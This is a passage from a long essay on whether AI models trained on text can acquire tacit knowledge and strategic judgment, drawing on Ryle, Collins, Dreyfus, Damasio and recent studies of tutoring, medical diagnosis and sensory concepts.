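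Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, used a regress argument in the 1940s against the view that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult rules well or badly, since they have to pick the relevant rule and see how it bears on the case. If the view were right, doing this intelligently would require consulting a further rule about picking and applying rules, then another about that one, and they would never act. So at some point people must apply a rule well without consulting another. An officer may know that he should protect his supply lines, but he can't work out from that maxim alone whether to take two companies off the ridge tonight to guard one bridge. Even with a longer manual, he would eventually have to judge for himself how its rules apply.

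Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view, intellectualism, in their paper "Knowing How" (2001). They argue that knowledge can guide an action without a separate act of consulting it. Someone opening a door knows that turning the knob will open it and acts on that knowledge without first reciting it, so the regress never starts. On their account, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one. The rider has to know this fact under what they call a practical mode of presentation, which means roughly as something to do and not just as something another cyclist does.

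Neither view settles whether text can teach skill. If Ryle is right, knowing what a manual says is not enough to apply it well, but that is also true of human readers, who still learn a lot from manuals. If Stanley and Williamson are right, skill is knowledge of facts, but text may fail to convey the "practical mode of presentation", the way a skilled person grasps those facts in order to act on them.

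The regress is a problem for a machine that works by looking up written rules, as the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pressed a related objection against the AI of that period. Training on text, however, leaves something in a model's weights that is closer to a disposition, Ryle's term for a skill, than to a rulebook. Such a model might still recite a maxim perfectly and misapply it, a failure of judgment that would show only in its choices.

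### Three reasons why knowledge stays unsaid

"Tacit" covers several obstacles. The sociologist Harry Collins (not the Collins who reviewed Tetlock's book) distinguished three of them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, because someone keeps it secret, doesn't realize that others need to hear it, or hasn't noticed that it matters. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from the early days of a type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down in a frame above the electrode. This shortened a lead and so lowered its inductance, which proved crucial. Builders could copy the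 arrangement without understanding the reason for it, and the explanation appeared in print only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the limits of the body. Collins remarks that a rider could balance a bicycle by using Polanyi's formula on an asteroid with almost no gravity, because the bicycle would topple very slowly. On Earth it topples too quickly for that, so riders rely on their nerves and muscles instead.

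Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society. Riding a bicycle in traffic, for example, requires a feel for what drivers expect and what a glance at a junction means. These conventions differ between cities and change over time. Collins regards this as the hardest kind of tacit knowledge for machines to acquire, because nobody could write out the conventions once and for all.

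Collins did not apply his scheme to strategy, but it fits well enough to be useful.

| Part of strategic judgment | Main kind | Why it stays unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Which delegate can really commit the other government | Relational | Those who know rarely need to write it down |
| The lowest price a seller would accept | Relational | The seller hides it |
| How far to trust a subordinate's optimistic reports | Relational | Writing it down would cause offence |
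| Hearing in a voice that somebody is bluffing | Somatic | Perception outruns description |
| Whether a naval exercise is routine or a threat | Collective | The meaning depends on conventions that shift |
| What an ally will regard as betrayal | Collective | The ally may not know until it happens |

Some of these entries could fit under another kind of tacit knowledge. For example, a negotiator who can hear a bluff also draws on conventions about how sincere people speak. But much of the list is relational, the kind that gives Non-transmission the least support, because somebody could still put it into words.

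Relational knowledge does reach print late, however. Collins and Thorne point out that as old relational knowledge passes into print, new work keeps producing more of it. The delay is serious where conditions change, because by the time a trading desk's habits reach a textbook, the market conditions that made them profitable may be gone.

### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Collective knowledge is the harder test for text, and Collins has unusual evidence about how people acquire it. He spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. He didn't build detectors or do the calculations, but he talked with the physicists constantly and came to follow their arguments. He and his colleague Robert Evans call this "interactional expertise", meaning fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. They contrast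 it with contributory expertise, which practitioners have.

To test the idea, physicists emailed questions about gravitational waves to Collins and to a gravitational-wave physicist, who both had to answer without looking anything up. Other physicists then read the two sets of answers and tried to tell who had written which. They could not do so reliably, though accounts of the result differ. According to *faking versus making*, an essay in the newsletter Back of Mind, all but one of the judges took Collins for the physicist. Nature's 2006 news report says that seven of nine judges could not decide and the other two chose Collins.

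Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, helps to explain the result by distinguishing what a community needs to develop a language from what one member needs to learn it. A community's language depends on its members' bodies, so people without hands would have few, if any, words for grips. But one member can learn the language without having a typical body, an idea Collins applies to deafness and colour-blindness.

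If somebody can learn to talk like a practitioner without practising, that weakens Dependence, at least for advisers, whose work is talk. It doesn't show that text alone would have been enough, because Collins learned mostly from conversation. He and Evans rank knowledge from reading the technical literature below interactional expertise, partly because an outsider can't tell which papers the specialists take seriously. The test was also easy, because a handful of questions answered by email measures whether somebody sounds right, which Maloo says models are good at, but not whether they would choose well if the experiment went wrong.

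### What Collins thinks of language models

Collins has written about machines and knowledge since the 1980s. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he called language models' improvement in handling language startling and thought they might keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. He also complained that they had no moral compass and produced fabrications as fluently as facts.

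In a later paper, Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that physicists learn which papers to take seriously by talking in small groups of trusted specialists, and that models have no access to this talk. Collins had once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one reader called it professionally done, but none of the physicists chose to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations mostly pointed back to the same small circle, and it read like a typical attack on relativity, a cause they considered long dead.

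Some of those reasons seem recoverable from text, though. Databases can show that a journal is obscure, that an author has few achievements, or that a small group of authors mostly cite one another. Collins and Thorne admit that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria by reading. They object that relying on what is statistically common would rule out every radical idea, and that good physicists stay alert to the unknown Einstein. That objection is fair against a crude filter, but a model trained on the history of physics has also read about many outsiders who turned out to be right, so it needn't treat unusual ideas as worthless.

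They also argue that models seem to grow cleverer mainly because people keep writing down the answers. Their evidence comes from the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning. In 2023 ChatGPT gave this standard answer even when the doors were made of glass, so that the contestant could see the car. Later versions handled the glass doors correctly, and Collins and Thorne suspect that the models had picked up online discussion of the trick or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

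In April 2025, researchers invented a new version of the Monty Hall problem in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models in their panel recommended switching to get the car, while all ten people whose answers they counted considered that a goat might be worth more after an apocalypse.

This difference is real, but it is weak evidence. The models are now well out of date. Collins and Thorne also discarded four of their 14 human replies, including a bare "yes" and an unexplained "No don't change", which removed the people who never mentioned the value of goats from the count. They also report that ChatGPT coped perfectly when Collins once kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. Few people are likely to have discussed that version online, and the paper calls the success a puzzle. The conclusion that models fail as soon as a question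 has no written discussion is much stronger than this evidence supports.

Collins and Thorne concede that a model could in principle sit in on a group of specialists and learn from their talk, as Collins did. They worry about who would control what it absorbed, and they say it would also need something like the general apprenticeship in physics that Collins never had. These obstacles make the right exposure hard to arrange, but they don't show that spoken or written words can't convey the knowledge.

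### Skills nobody can state still leave traces

A skill that an expert can't put into words may still be recoverable from records of what the expert did, though people often conclude that it isn't.

Suppose a negotiator always walks out when the other side's finance director is absent, which happens at half of the meetings, but has never noticed the pattern. If the minutes list who attended, a learner with enough minutes can predict every walkout, even though the negotiator couldn't have explained why he left. If the minutes omit attendance and nothing else in them varies with it, no learner can do better than a coin toss. Real records usually fall between these two cases. For example, the minutes might omit attendance but record that the other side's chairman says he must "check the figures" at 80% of the meetings the director misses and 20% of those she attends. A reader who predicts a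 walkout whenever this phrase appears will be right 80% of the time.

So whether a model can learn the cue from text depends on whether the cue, or some trace of it, was recorded. If the fire officer wrote in his log only that he withdrew his crew, a model trained on the log would not learn from it that the roof was spongy.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tacit knowledge can be recovered from records of mathematics tutoring. The data were real online conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake, each paired with the novice tutor's original reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is meant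 to achieve.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract how the experts think. They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, randomly assigned them to five conditions, and had each person respond to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 10 on how useful and how caring they were. The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's on the same conversations.

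| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Extracted from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Stated by experts in interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| Extracted from conversations, in any format | 91 | −0.09 |

The guide extracted without a fixed format closed the gap between novices and experts, and it beat the experts' own guide by about 0.52 points, a statistically clear difference. The estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for the best condition runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the novices may still have been noticeably worse than the experts or somewhat better.

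The extracted guide's advantage was mostly in caring, where it led by 0.82 points. Cho and colleagues found no significant difference in usefulness. The extracted guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the answers from novices who had read it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Any experienced teacher could have offered that advice. The interview guide also included encouragement, but only as one of many options. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for Polanyi's paradox than Cho and colleagues suggest, since the experts could easily have given this advice and may not have thought to stress it. In Collins's terms, the model probably recovered relational tacit knowledge.

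There is some evidence that GPT-4o extracted more than politeness. In a companion study, GPT-4o wrote the replies to pupils itself. Its replies scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness when it used the extracted guide than when it used general teaching tips from two university websites, though the overall scores were about the same. Guides based on only one to three conversations gave poor and unstable results, and quality improved with more conversations before levelling off. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from early 2024, did the task poorly, and the experts' guide worked better than anything it extracted.

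Using a model to mark the answers is a weakness. When Cho and colleagues asked eight experienced tutors to score a sample, the tutors' rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more to a pupil struggling with multiplication.

The larger limit for strategy is that the pupils were not opponents. "Begin with praise" still works on a child who has heard it before, but a rule extracted from a negotiator's transcripts may stop working once the other side can extract it too. Researchers have also distilled handbooks from records of games, where that problem is unavoidable. Online tutoring also leaves an unusually complete record, because the tutor sees little beyond the messages on the screen. Cho and colleagues name negotiation as a field where their result might not hold.

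### Diagnosis from written cases

Medicine resembles strategy more closely in one way, because a doctor must decide what to find out before deciding what to do. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system that works this way. It asks about the patient's history, chooses tests based on the answers and keeps revising its hypotheses, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

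*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier public version of the research, describes the set-up. The system or the physician starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific question or test order. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Of the other two, one watches costs and one checks for errors.

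The Chinese outlet DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) recounts a case from the Science paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own ran a series of tests for nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to a past gastric bypass and a diet with hardly any fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

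This is good evidence against a strong form of Non-transmission. People usually attribute the ability to decide what to ask next, and to drop a favourite theory when the facts contradict it, to years of treating patients. Memorisation of the published cases probably doesn't explain the result. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on those.

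But somebody had already examined these patients. In the scurvy case, a clinician looked into the mouth, noticed the gums and chose to record them. A model that reasons well from such observations hasn't shown that it could have made them. Case reports in a teaching journal also benefit from hindsight, because their authors know the diagnosis when they select the details. When a doctor or model ordered a test that the original case didn't mention, the Gatekeeper generated a plausible result. And none of the journal's patients was healthy, so the evaluation couldn't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in somebody with a cold. An adviser on military warnings needs to avoid similar false alarms, since most suspicious troop movements don't lead to war.

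A separate study partly answers the objection about hindsight. It used the ordinary hospital records of 76 real emergency patients, often just vital signs, basic personal details and a brief note by staff. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*, the AI was exactly or nearly right 67% of the time, against 50% and 55% for two physicians. Staff had still made the observations the AI relied on. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves.

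Another of Nori and colleagues' cases shows how these diagnostic tests differ from strategy. A man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had secretly drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, attributed his condition to his antibiotics and spent $3,431 on tests, including a brain scan. MAI-DxO asked whether he had swallowed any sanitizer, was told that he had, and confirmed it for $795. The question was excellent, but the Gatekeeper follows instructions to disclose what a proper question would reveal. A real patient might have lied, and a foreign minister asked about his government's intentions very often would.

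### What opponents keep out of the record

People in an adversarial domain have reasons to keep the most useful knowledge out of print, or to print something false. The knowledge they withhold is a clear example of relational tacit knowledge, because anyone who has it could state it in a sentence.

The best-known insider account of the Cuban missile crisis left out part of the deal that ended it. On 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be withdrawn, provided that Moscow kept quiet about it. The public story was that American firmness had made the Soviet Union back down. Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), denied that there had been a bargain. Theodore Sorensen, who had edited the book, admitted only in 1989 that the diaries treated the missiles in Turkey as an explicit part of the deal and that he had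 changed this. For twenty years, readers of the memoir could learn the wrong lesson about how to end a nuclear crisis. A generation of officials did learn it, and a model trained on the books of that period would have learned it too.

Intentions are even harder to recover from text than deals. A government that plans to give way at the last moment has good reason to write that it never will, and its public statements may be identical to those of a government that means it. Later events don't always reveal whether the government was bluffing, and the participants may never write it down.

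Text also leaves out many failures, because people are less likely to publish them than successes. Suppose 200 companies open a negotiation with an ultimatum and it works for half of them. If 60% of the winners tell the story in a memoir or a business magazine, but only 10% of the losers do, the published record contains 60 successes and 10 failures, and the tactic seems to work 86% of the time. Collecting more stories of the same kind won't help, because the proportion stays the same. A reader who knew that winners publish six times as often as losers could divide the successes by six and recover the even split. Text contains a good deal about such selective reporting, including the funds that disappear from performance tables, but exact rates are seldom available.

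Experience fills only some of these gaps. A veteran diplomat doesn't know the other side's secret instructions either. But he does know his own side's private history: the offers that never became public, the threats his government didn't mean, and the meetings that everyone agreed not to acknowledge. This gives him an advantage over a model trained on published text. Much of that history is recorded in cables, minutes and emails, which a ministry could put in a model's context window if it accepted the security risk. The model would still lack the conversations that nobody minuted, as would the diplomat's successor.

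## Bodies, emotions and personal stakes

Some critics would expect a model to lack judgment even if it were trained on every document in a ministry's archive. It has no body, no feelings and nothing to lose, and they think no document can make up for this. Their objection combines three claims: that understanding words requires sensory contact with the world, that skill requires a body, and that good choices require emotion and a personal stake. People often shift between these claims without separating them. But a system might understand what a blockade is without being able to steer a ship, and it is a further question whether it could advise on a blockade without fearing the consequences.

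### The octopus and the bear

The best-known argument about meaning comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which is usually about something outside language. A system trained only on text receives the expressions without the intents, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning even in principle.

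Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, A accepts the reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that a lot. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a stick or a bear is. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

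As a forecast about text-trained models, this has not proved accurate, because current assistants give sensible advice about bears. One reason is that the octopus overheard only two people chatting, while a model has read field guides, park rangers' advice and survivors' stories. Bender and Koller could answer that their claim is about meaning, not usefulness. But *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that their definition denies meaning even to a translation system that uses a rich internal model of the world, if it learned that model from language alone. Under that definition, the octopus argument could be correct and still give a minister no reason to expect bad advice.

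Philosophers have also challenged the claim about meaning. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe the worry that a model's sentence about apples means no more than a figure that ants accidentally trace in the sand. They reply, as Rhee summarizes it in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), that the words a model learns from have a history of people using them to refer to things. A schoolchild can refer to Napoleon without having met him because other speakers passed the name down. Rhee accepts this but adds that it doesn't explain how the inherited link guides what a model does. That gap is the important part for judgment, since the schoolchild may know nothing about Napoleon's campaigns.

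Another reply appeals to structure. From the distances between fifty unnamed towns, you could draw a map, though you wouldn't know which way up it went or whether it was a mirror image. If you then learned where three of the towns were, you would know where all the others were too, provided the three didn't lie in a line. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus story is most forceful if causal contact is the only way for a representation to be about the world, and a matching structure might be another way. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) offers some evidence that text preserves such structure, reporting that models trained on language and models trained on images come to arrange concepts in similar patterns.

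### What words carry about the senses

John Locke thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow and still take yellow to be a texture. Research with people blind from birth suggests that people can learn more about colour from conversation than he thought. According to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), people born blind understand, as sighted people do, that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why.

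Blind people don't seem to learn what animals look like mainly by memorizing descriptions. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, had blind and sighted people sort 30 animals by appearance. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture, but only 0.35 for colour, even though sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. The blind participants apparently inferred an animal's looks from what kind of animal it was, giving bats the skin of mammals and the shape of birds. That method fails for colour, because you can't infer that a flamingo is pink from knowing that it is a bird.

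The purpose a man-made object was designed for can be a clue to its appearance. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked people how many colours they would expect in objects such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with both groups. GPT-4's explanation of its answer for the manual included the phrase "most I've seen", though Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text.

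These results are good evidence that people can learn a lot about appearance without sight. They don't show that a body is unnecessary, because blind people still touch things, hear and spend their lives among other people.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour) tested more of the senses. It compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 dimensions with those of thousands of people. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, did not involve a specific sense or movement. Six measured how strongly people experience what a word refers to through a particular sense, and five concerned actions with a particular part of the body. The table counts the dimensions on which, within the limits of the statistical tests, a model's ratings resembled a person's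 at least as closely as another person's did.

| Model | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst on movement, perhaps because people seldom write down which muscles they use. All four models are from 2023, and GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 suggests that the gap can narrow. Xu and colleagues attribute much of that lead to training on images, because GPT-4 improved most on the dimensions closest to vision. But the two models also differed in other ways, and researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained on images, as Hauptman and colleagues' description shows.

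Text can also supply some of what models miss by not having bodies. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of how they experience words through their senses and movements. The match between the model's and people's maps of which concepts are alike rose from 0.19 to 0.72, though the only new information the model received was those ratings. What it learned may be narrow, because a version trained on question-and-answer exercises improved far less at giving ratings.

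Strategy mostly uses abstract concepts such as honour, threat and legitimacy, which nobody learns by touch. Even much newer models still differ from people in what they associate with such concepts. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. The models listed more word associations than people do and fewer feelings and inner states. The researchers also compared how the kinds of answer varied from noun to noun. The best model's pattern correlated with the human one at 0.38, while they estimated that two groups of people would reach 0.97. The people had worked with German words and the models with English translations, which may have widened the gap, but a second experiment with different words gave nearly the same result.

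When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate words on such dimensions directly, the best one came within about 0.1 of human agreement. It seems that the models have much of the knowledge but, unlike people, don't bring it up unprompted. An adviser with this habit might analyse the terms of a ceasefire without mentioning that one clause will humiliate the other side, but explain the humiliation very well when asked. This example is only a guess, because the experiment didn't test advice.

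### Dreyfus and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of early AI, developed the fullest argument that skill needs a body. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, set out part of it in a 1980 report for the US Air Force on how people progress from novice to expert. Hubert later added ideas from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. The combined argument has four premises.

- Beginners follow rules that they can apply without understanding the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
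- Experts respond to the situation as a whole and don't apply rules, even unconsciously. In a gallery, people step back from a large painting until it looks right, without working out a distance.
- Learners reach this stage only if they are emotionally involved, so that success delights them and mistakes hurt.
- What strikes an expert as relevant depends on having a human body, with its size, abilities and needs. A chair looks like something to sit on only to a creature that bends in the right places and gets tired.

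It follows that a machine without such a body and such involvement cannot have an expert's skill.

Dreyfus's description of experts fits the fire officers fairly well, although they also imagined an action's consequences before taking it, which is closer to deliberation than he allowed. But the description is mainly an argument against machines that look up written rules. Neural networks don't do that, as Dreyfus acknowledged in the 1992 edition of his book on the limits of computers. He then argued that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs. Applied to text-trained models, his argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about the body.

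Chess, one of the Dreyfus brothers' favourite examples of intuitive expertise, is an awkward case for that premise. They had an international master, Julio Kaplan, play at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard through headphones, and he still held his own against a slightly weaker player. Yet programs with no body have played better than any human for about twenty years. Dreyfus could fairly reply that people don't play as these programs do, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, but he would be conceding that a machine can play superbly without playing as people do.

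Some strategic tasks do resemble his examples, because the people doing them take in information and respond through their bodies. An officer who brings a boat alongside a ship that refuses to stop has to feel the swell and react faster than he can reason. A sergeant may sense from his soldiers' posture and silence that they are close to breaking.

The people drafting the plan for that blockade, by contrast, work from intelligence reports and legal opinions and have hours or days to do it. They choose a line on a chart, list the forbidden goods, and write rules for when a captain may fire. They need to know what a boarding party can manage in rough seas. Somebody first had to learn this at sea, but the drafters can get it from that person's report. A text-trained model is in a similar position to the drafters and is poorly placed to steer a ship.

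A model that sees only the transcript of a meeting misses facial expressions, pauses and tone, but people overrate how much these cues reveal. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that, despite the ruthlessness he thought he saw in Hitler's face, Hitler seemed a man who would keep his word. German troops occupied Prague six months later. A 2006 review of lie-detection research by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the experiments involved strangers with little at stake, so a diplomat who has known a counterpart for years may do better.

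### Damasio's gamblers

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made the most influential scientific case for the claim about emotion in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He had studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients kept their intelligence and memory but felt little emotion, and they made ruinous decisions about money, work and other people.

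Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that when a choice turns out badly, the body reacts with a racing heart, sweat or a tight stomach, and the ventromedial cortex links that reaction to the kind of situation that produced it. When the person later considers a similar choice, the brain brings back the bodily state, or a simulation of it, and the option feels bad before the person has reasoned about it. This quickly rules out some options and leaves a manageable number to consider. Without these markers, a patient has to weigh every option and may never finish.

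Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara led the design of the Iowa gambling task to test such patients. A player with $2,000 of play money draws 100 cards from four decks. Two of the decks pay $100 a card, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 a card, but every ten cards bring just $250 in losses, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the decks with the smaller prizes, while the patients kept returning to the bad ones. In a 1997 experiment, healthy players also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it, but the patients never developed this response.

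Later work weakened this interpretation considerably. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully in 2004 and found that those who chose well usually already knew which decks were better, so an unconscious bodily signal was hardly needed to explain their choices. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they reordered the cards so that losses came sooner, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. Patients whose nerves no longer produce normal bodily reactions, such as changes in heart rate, can also still do well at the task.

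The patients' disastrous lives are still good evidence that people need some quick sense of what matters, but the experiments don't show that this sense has to depend on the body. A few lines of code could find the good decks by keeping a running average for each one, with no bodily response. Reinforcement learning does something loosely similar for a text-trained model, because outcomes in training make the model more or less likely to take similar kinds of action later. But it does this only for the kinds of outcome that developers include in training, and they don't usually include losing a war.

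### A commander who cannot feel fear

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, applied similar ideas to war in his 2021 book *I, Warbot*. Human strategists are social animals whose fear, anger and pride affect when they fight and when they stop. He argued that machines lack what his later paper *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) calls this "embodied, emotional substrate", and he thought the difference would matter "for better and for worse". Payne now says that researchers in that period had to theorize without data on how AI systems actually decide. He has since had models make the decisions in simulated nuclear crises.

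In July 1914, the fear of mobilizing too late hurried governments towards war. But in October 1962, Kennedy's and Khrushchev's fear of where events were heading probably made them more careful.

A commander who knew everything that other commanders know but couldn't feel fear would therefore make different mistakes from theirs.

| Situation | Error that fearlessness removes | Error that it adds |
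|---|---|---|
| Sudden danger | Panicking, or abandoning a position he could hold | Staying where he should leave |
| An ambiguous warning | Striking first out of fright | Giving the warning too little attention |
| A recent loss | Refusing the next good gamble | Repeating a bad one |
| Judging other people | Taking his own fear for evidence of hostile intent | Overlooking how fear moves soldiers and opponents |

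Some real people come close to this. One of Damasio's patients drove to an appointment on icy roads and calmly did the right thing where other drivers braked in panic and skidded. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, and he spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each. A woman known as SM, who has damage to both amygdalae (brain structures important for fear), stayed calm when a man in a park held a knife to her throat, and he let her go. She walked through the same park the next day.

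Fearlessness helps in some gambles and hurts in others. Baba Shiv and colleagues gave people $20 and let them bet a dollar on each of 20 coin tosses, where a win paid $2.50. Each dollar bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to bet every time. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet on 84% of the tosses, while healthy people bet on 58%, and the patients ended up with more money. In the Iowa task, patients with a similar lack of feeling lost money because the decks with the larger wins had even larger losses. War involves both kinds of gamble, and a commander won't always know which kind he faces.

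Knowledge can correct some of the added errors. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that SM was very poor at recognizing fear in photographs of faces because she didn't look at the eyes. When they told her to look there, she recognized fear normally, but only while they kept reminding her. Models likewise gave more human-like answers about inner states when Chlapanis and colleagues asked about those states directly. A staff officer could ask such a commander, or a model, how frightened the other side is likely to be and what that fear might lead it to do. But someone has to remember to ask, and the officers under the most pressure may be the most likely to forget.

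Unlike the fearless commander, a text-trained model has learned from what frightened people wrote, and it can reproduce their alarm as well as their analysis. Chlapanis and colleagues mention that researchers have found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. Rhee thinks such patterns can influence what a model does, but does not take them as evidence that it feels anything. If Damasio's markers matter because they steer choices, a model might have some form of that steering without the feeling.

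Personal stakes can affect judgment even without fear. A general who feels no fear can still want to keep his command, which may lead him to check his plan twice or to hold a hopeless position because a retreat would end his career. The superforecasters risked little more than a worse score and still forecast well, so estimating probabilities doesn't seem to require high personal stakes. Deciding how to act on those probabilities may require more, because it means caring properly about the people who will suffer the consequences. A leader's own stake guarantees that care only when he stands to lose what they do, and in war leaders are often safer than their soldiers.

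### What cameras and robots would change

If meaning did require sensory contact, the natural remedy would be to train models on images and sound. Developers already train models such as Claude Opus 5 on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that images help most with visual concepts. But Chlapanis and colleagues found that multimodal training did not close the gap for abstract concepts, which matter more to a foreign ministry. Adding other senses might not help much either. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) raises the possibility that some senses contribute little to people's own concepts beyond what language and vision provide.

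Robots would do more for bodily skill. A model that controls a robot gets immediate feedback when it drops a crate or misjudges a step, which is close to the learning conditions Kahneman and Klein recommend. It might eventually handle the boat alongside the blockade runner. Dreyfus would object that a robot still lacks human needs, so it would misjudge what is relevant. But if a strategist's bodily skill consists largely of reading other people, a robot could handle crates for years without acquiring it. Video of real negotiations, with a record of who was bluffing, would be better training for that, though few governments would release it.

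Cameras and robot bodies would not give a model a personal stake. A developer can penalize a robot for damaging itself, but that penalty is a score like any other in reinforcement learning, and self-preservation is a doubtful quality in a military adviser. The most plausible reading of the claim about feeling is that bad outcomes for other people should weigh heavily in the model's choices. A developer could train for that with text alone, by having the model make decisions in simulated crises and scoring it on what happens to everyone involved, provided the simulated consequences are roughly accurate.

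## Generalization from text to new situations

A model trained in simulated crises would still rely heavily on what it had learned from reading, and a real crisis would differ from both the simulations and the books. Ceiling, the premise that a text-trained model can acquire only what text carries, implies that such a model would have little to guide it in a real crisis. The premise can be tested if "what text carries" means what authors put into words. If the premise is true, a model shouldn't learn to represent things that its training text never mentions, or reach correct conclusions that nobody has written down.

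### What a predictor has to keep track of

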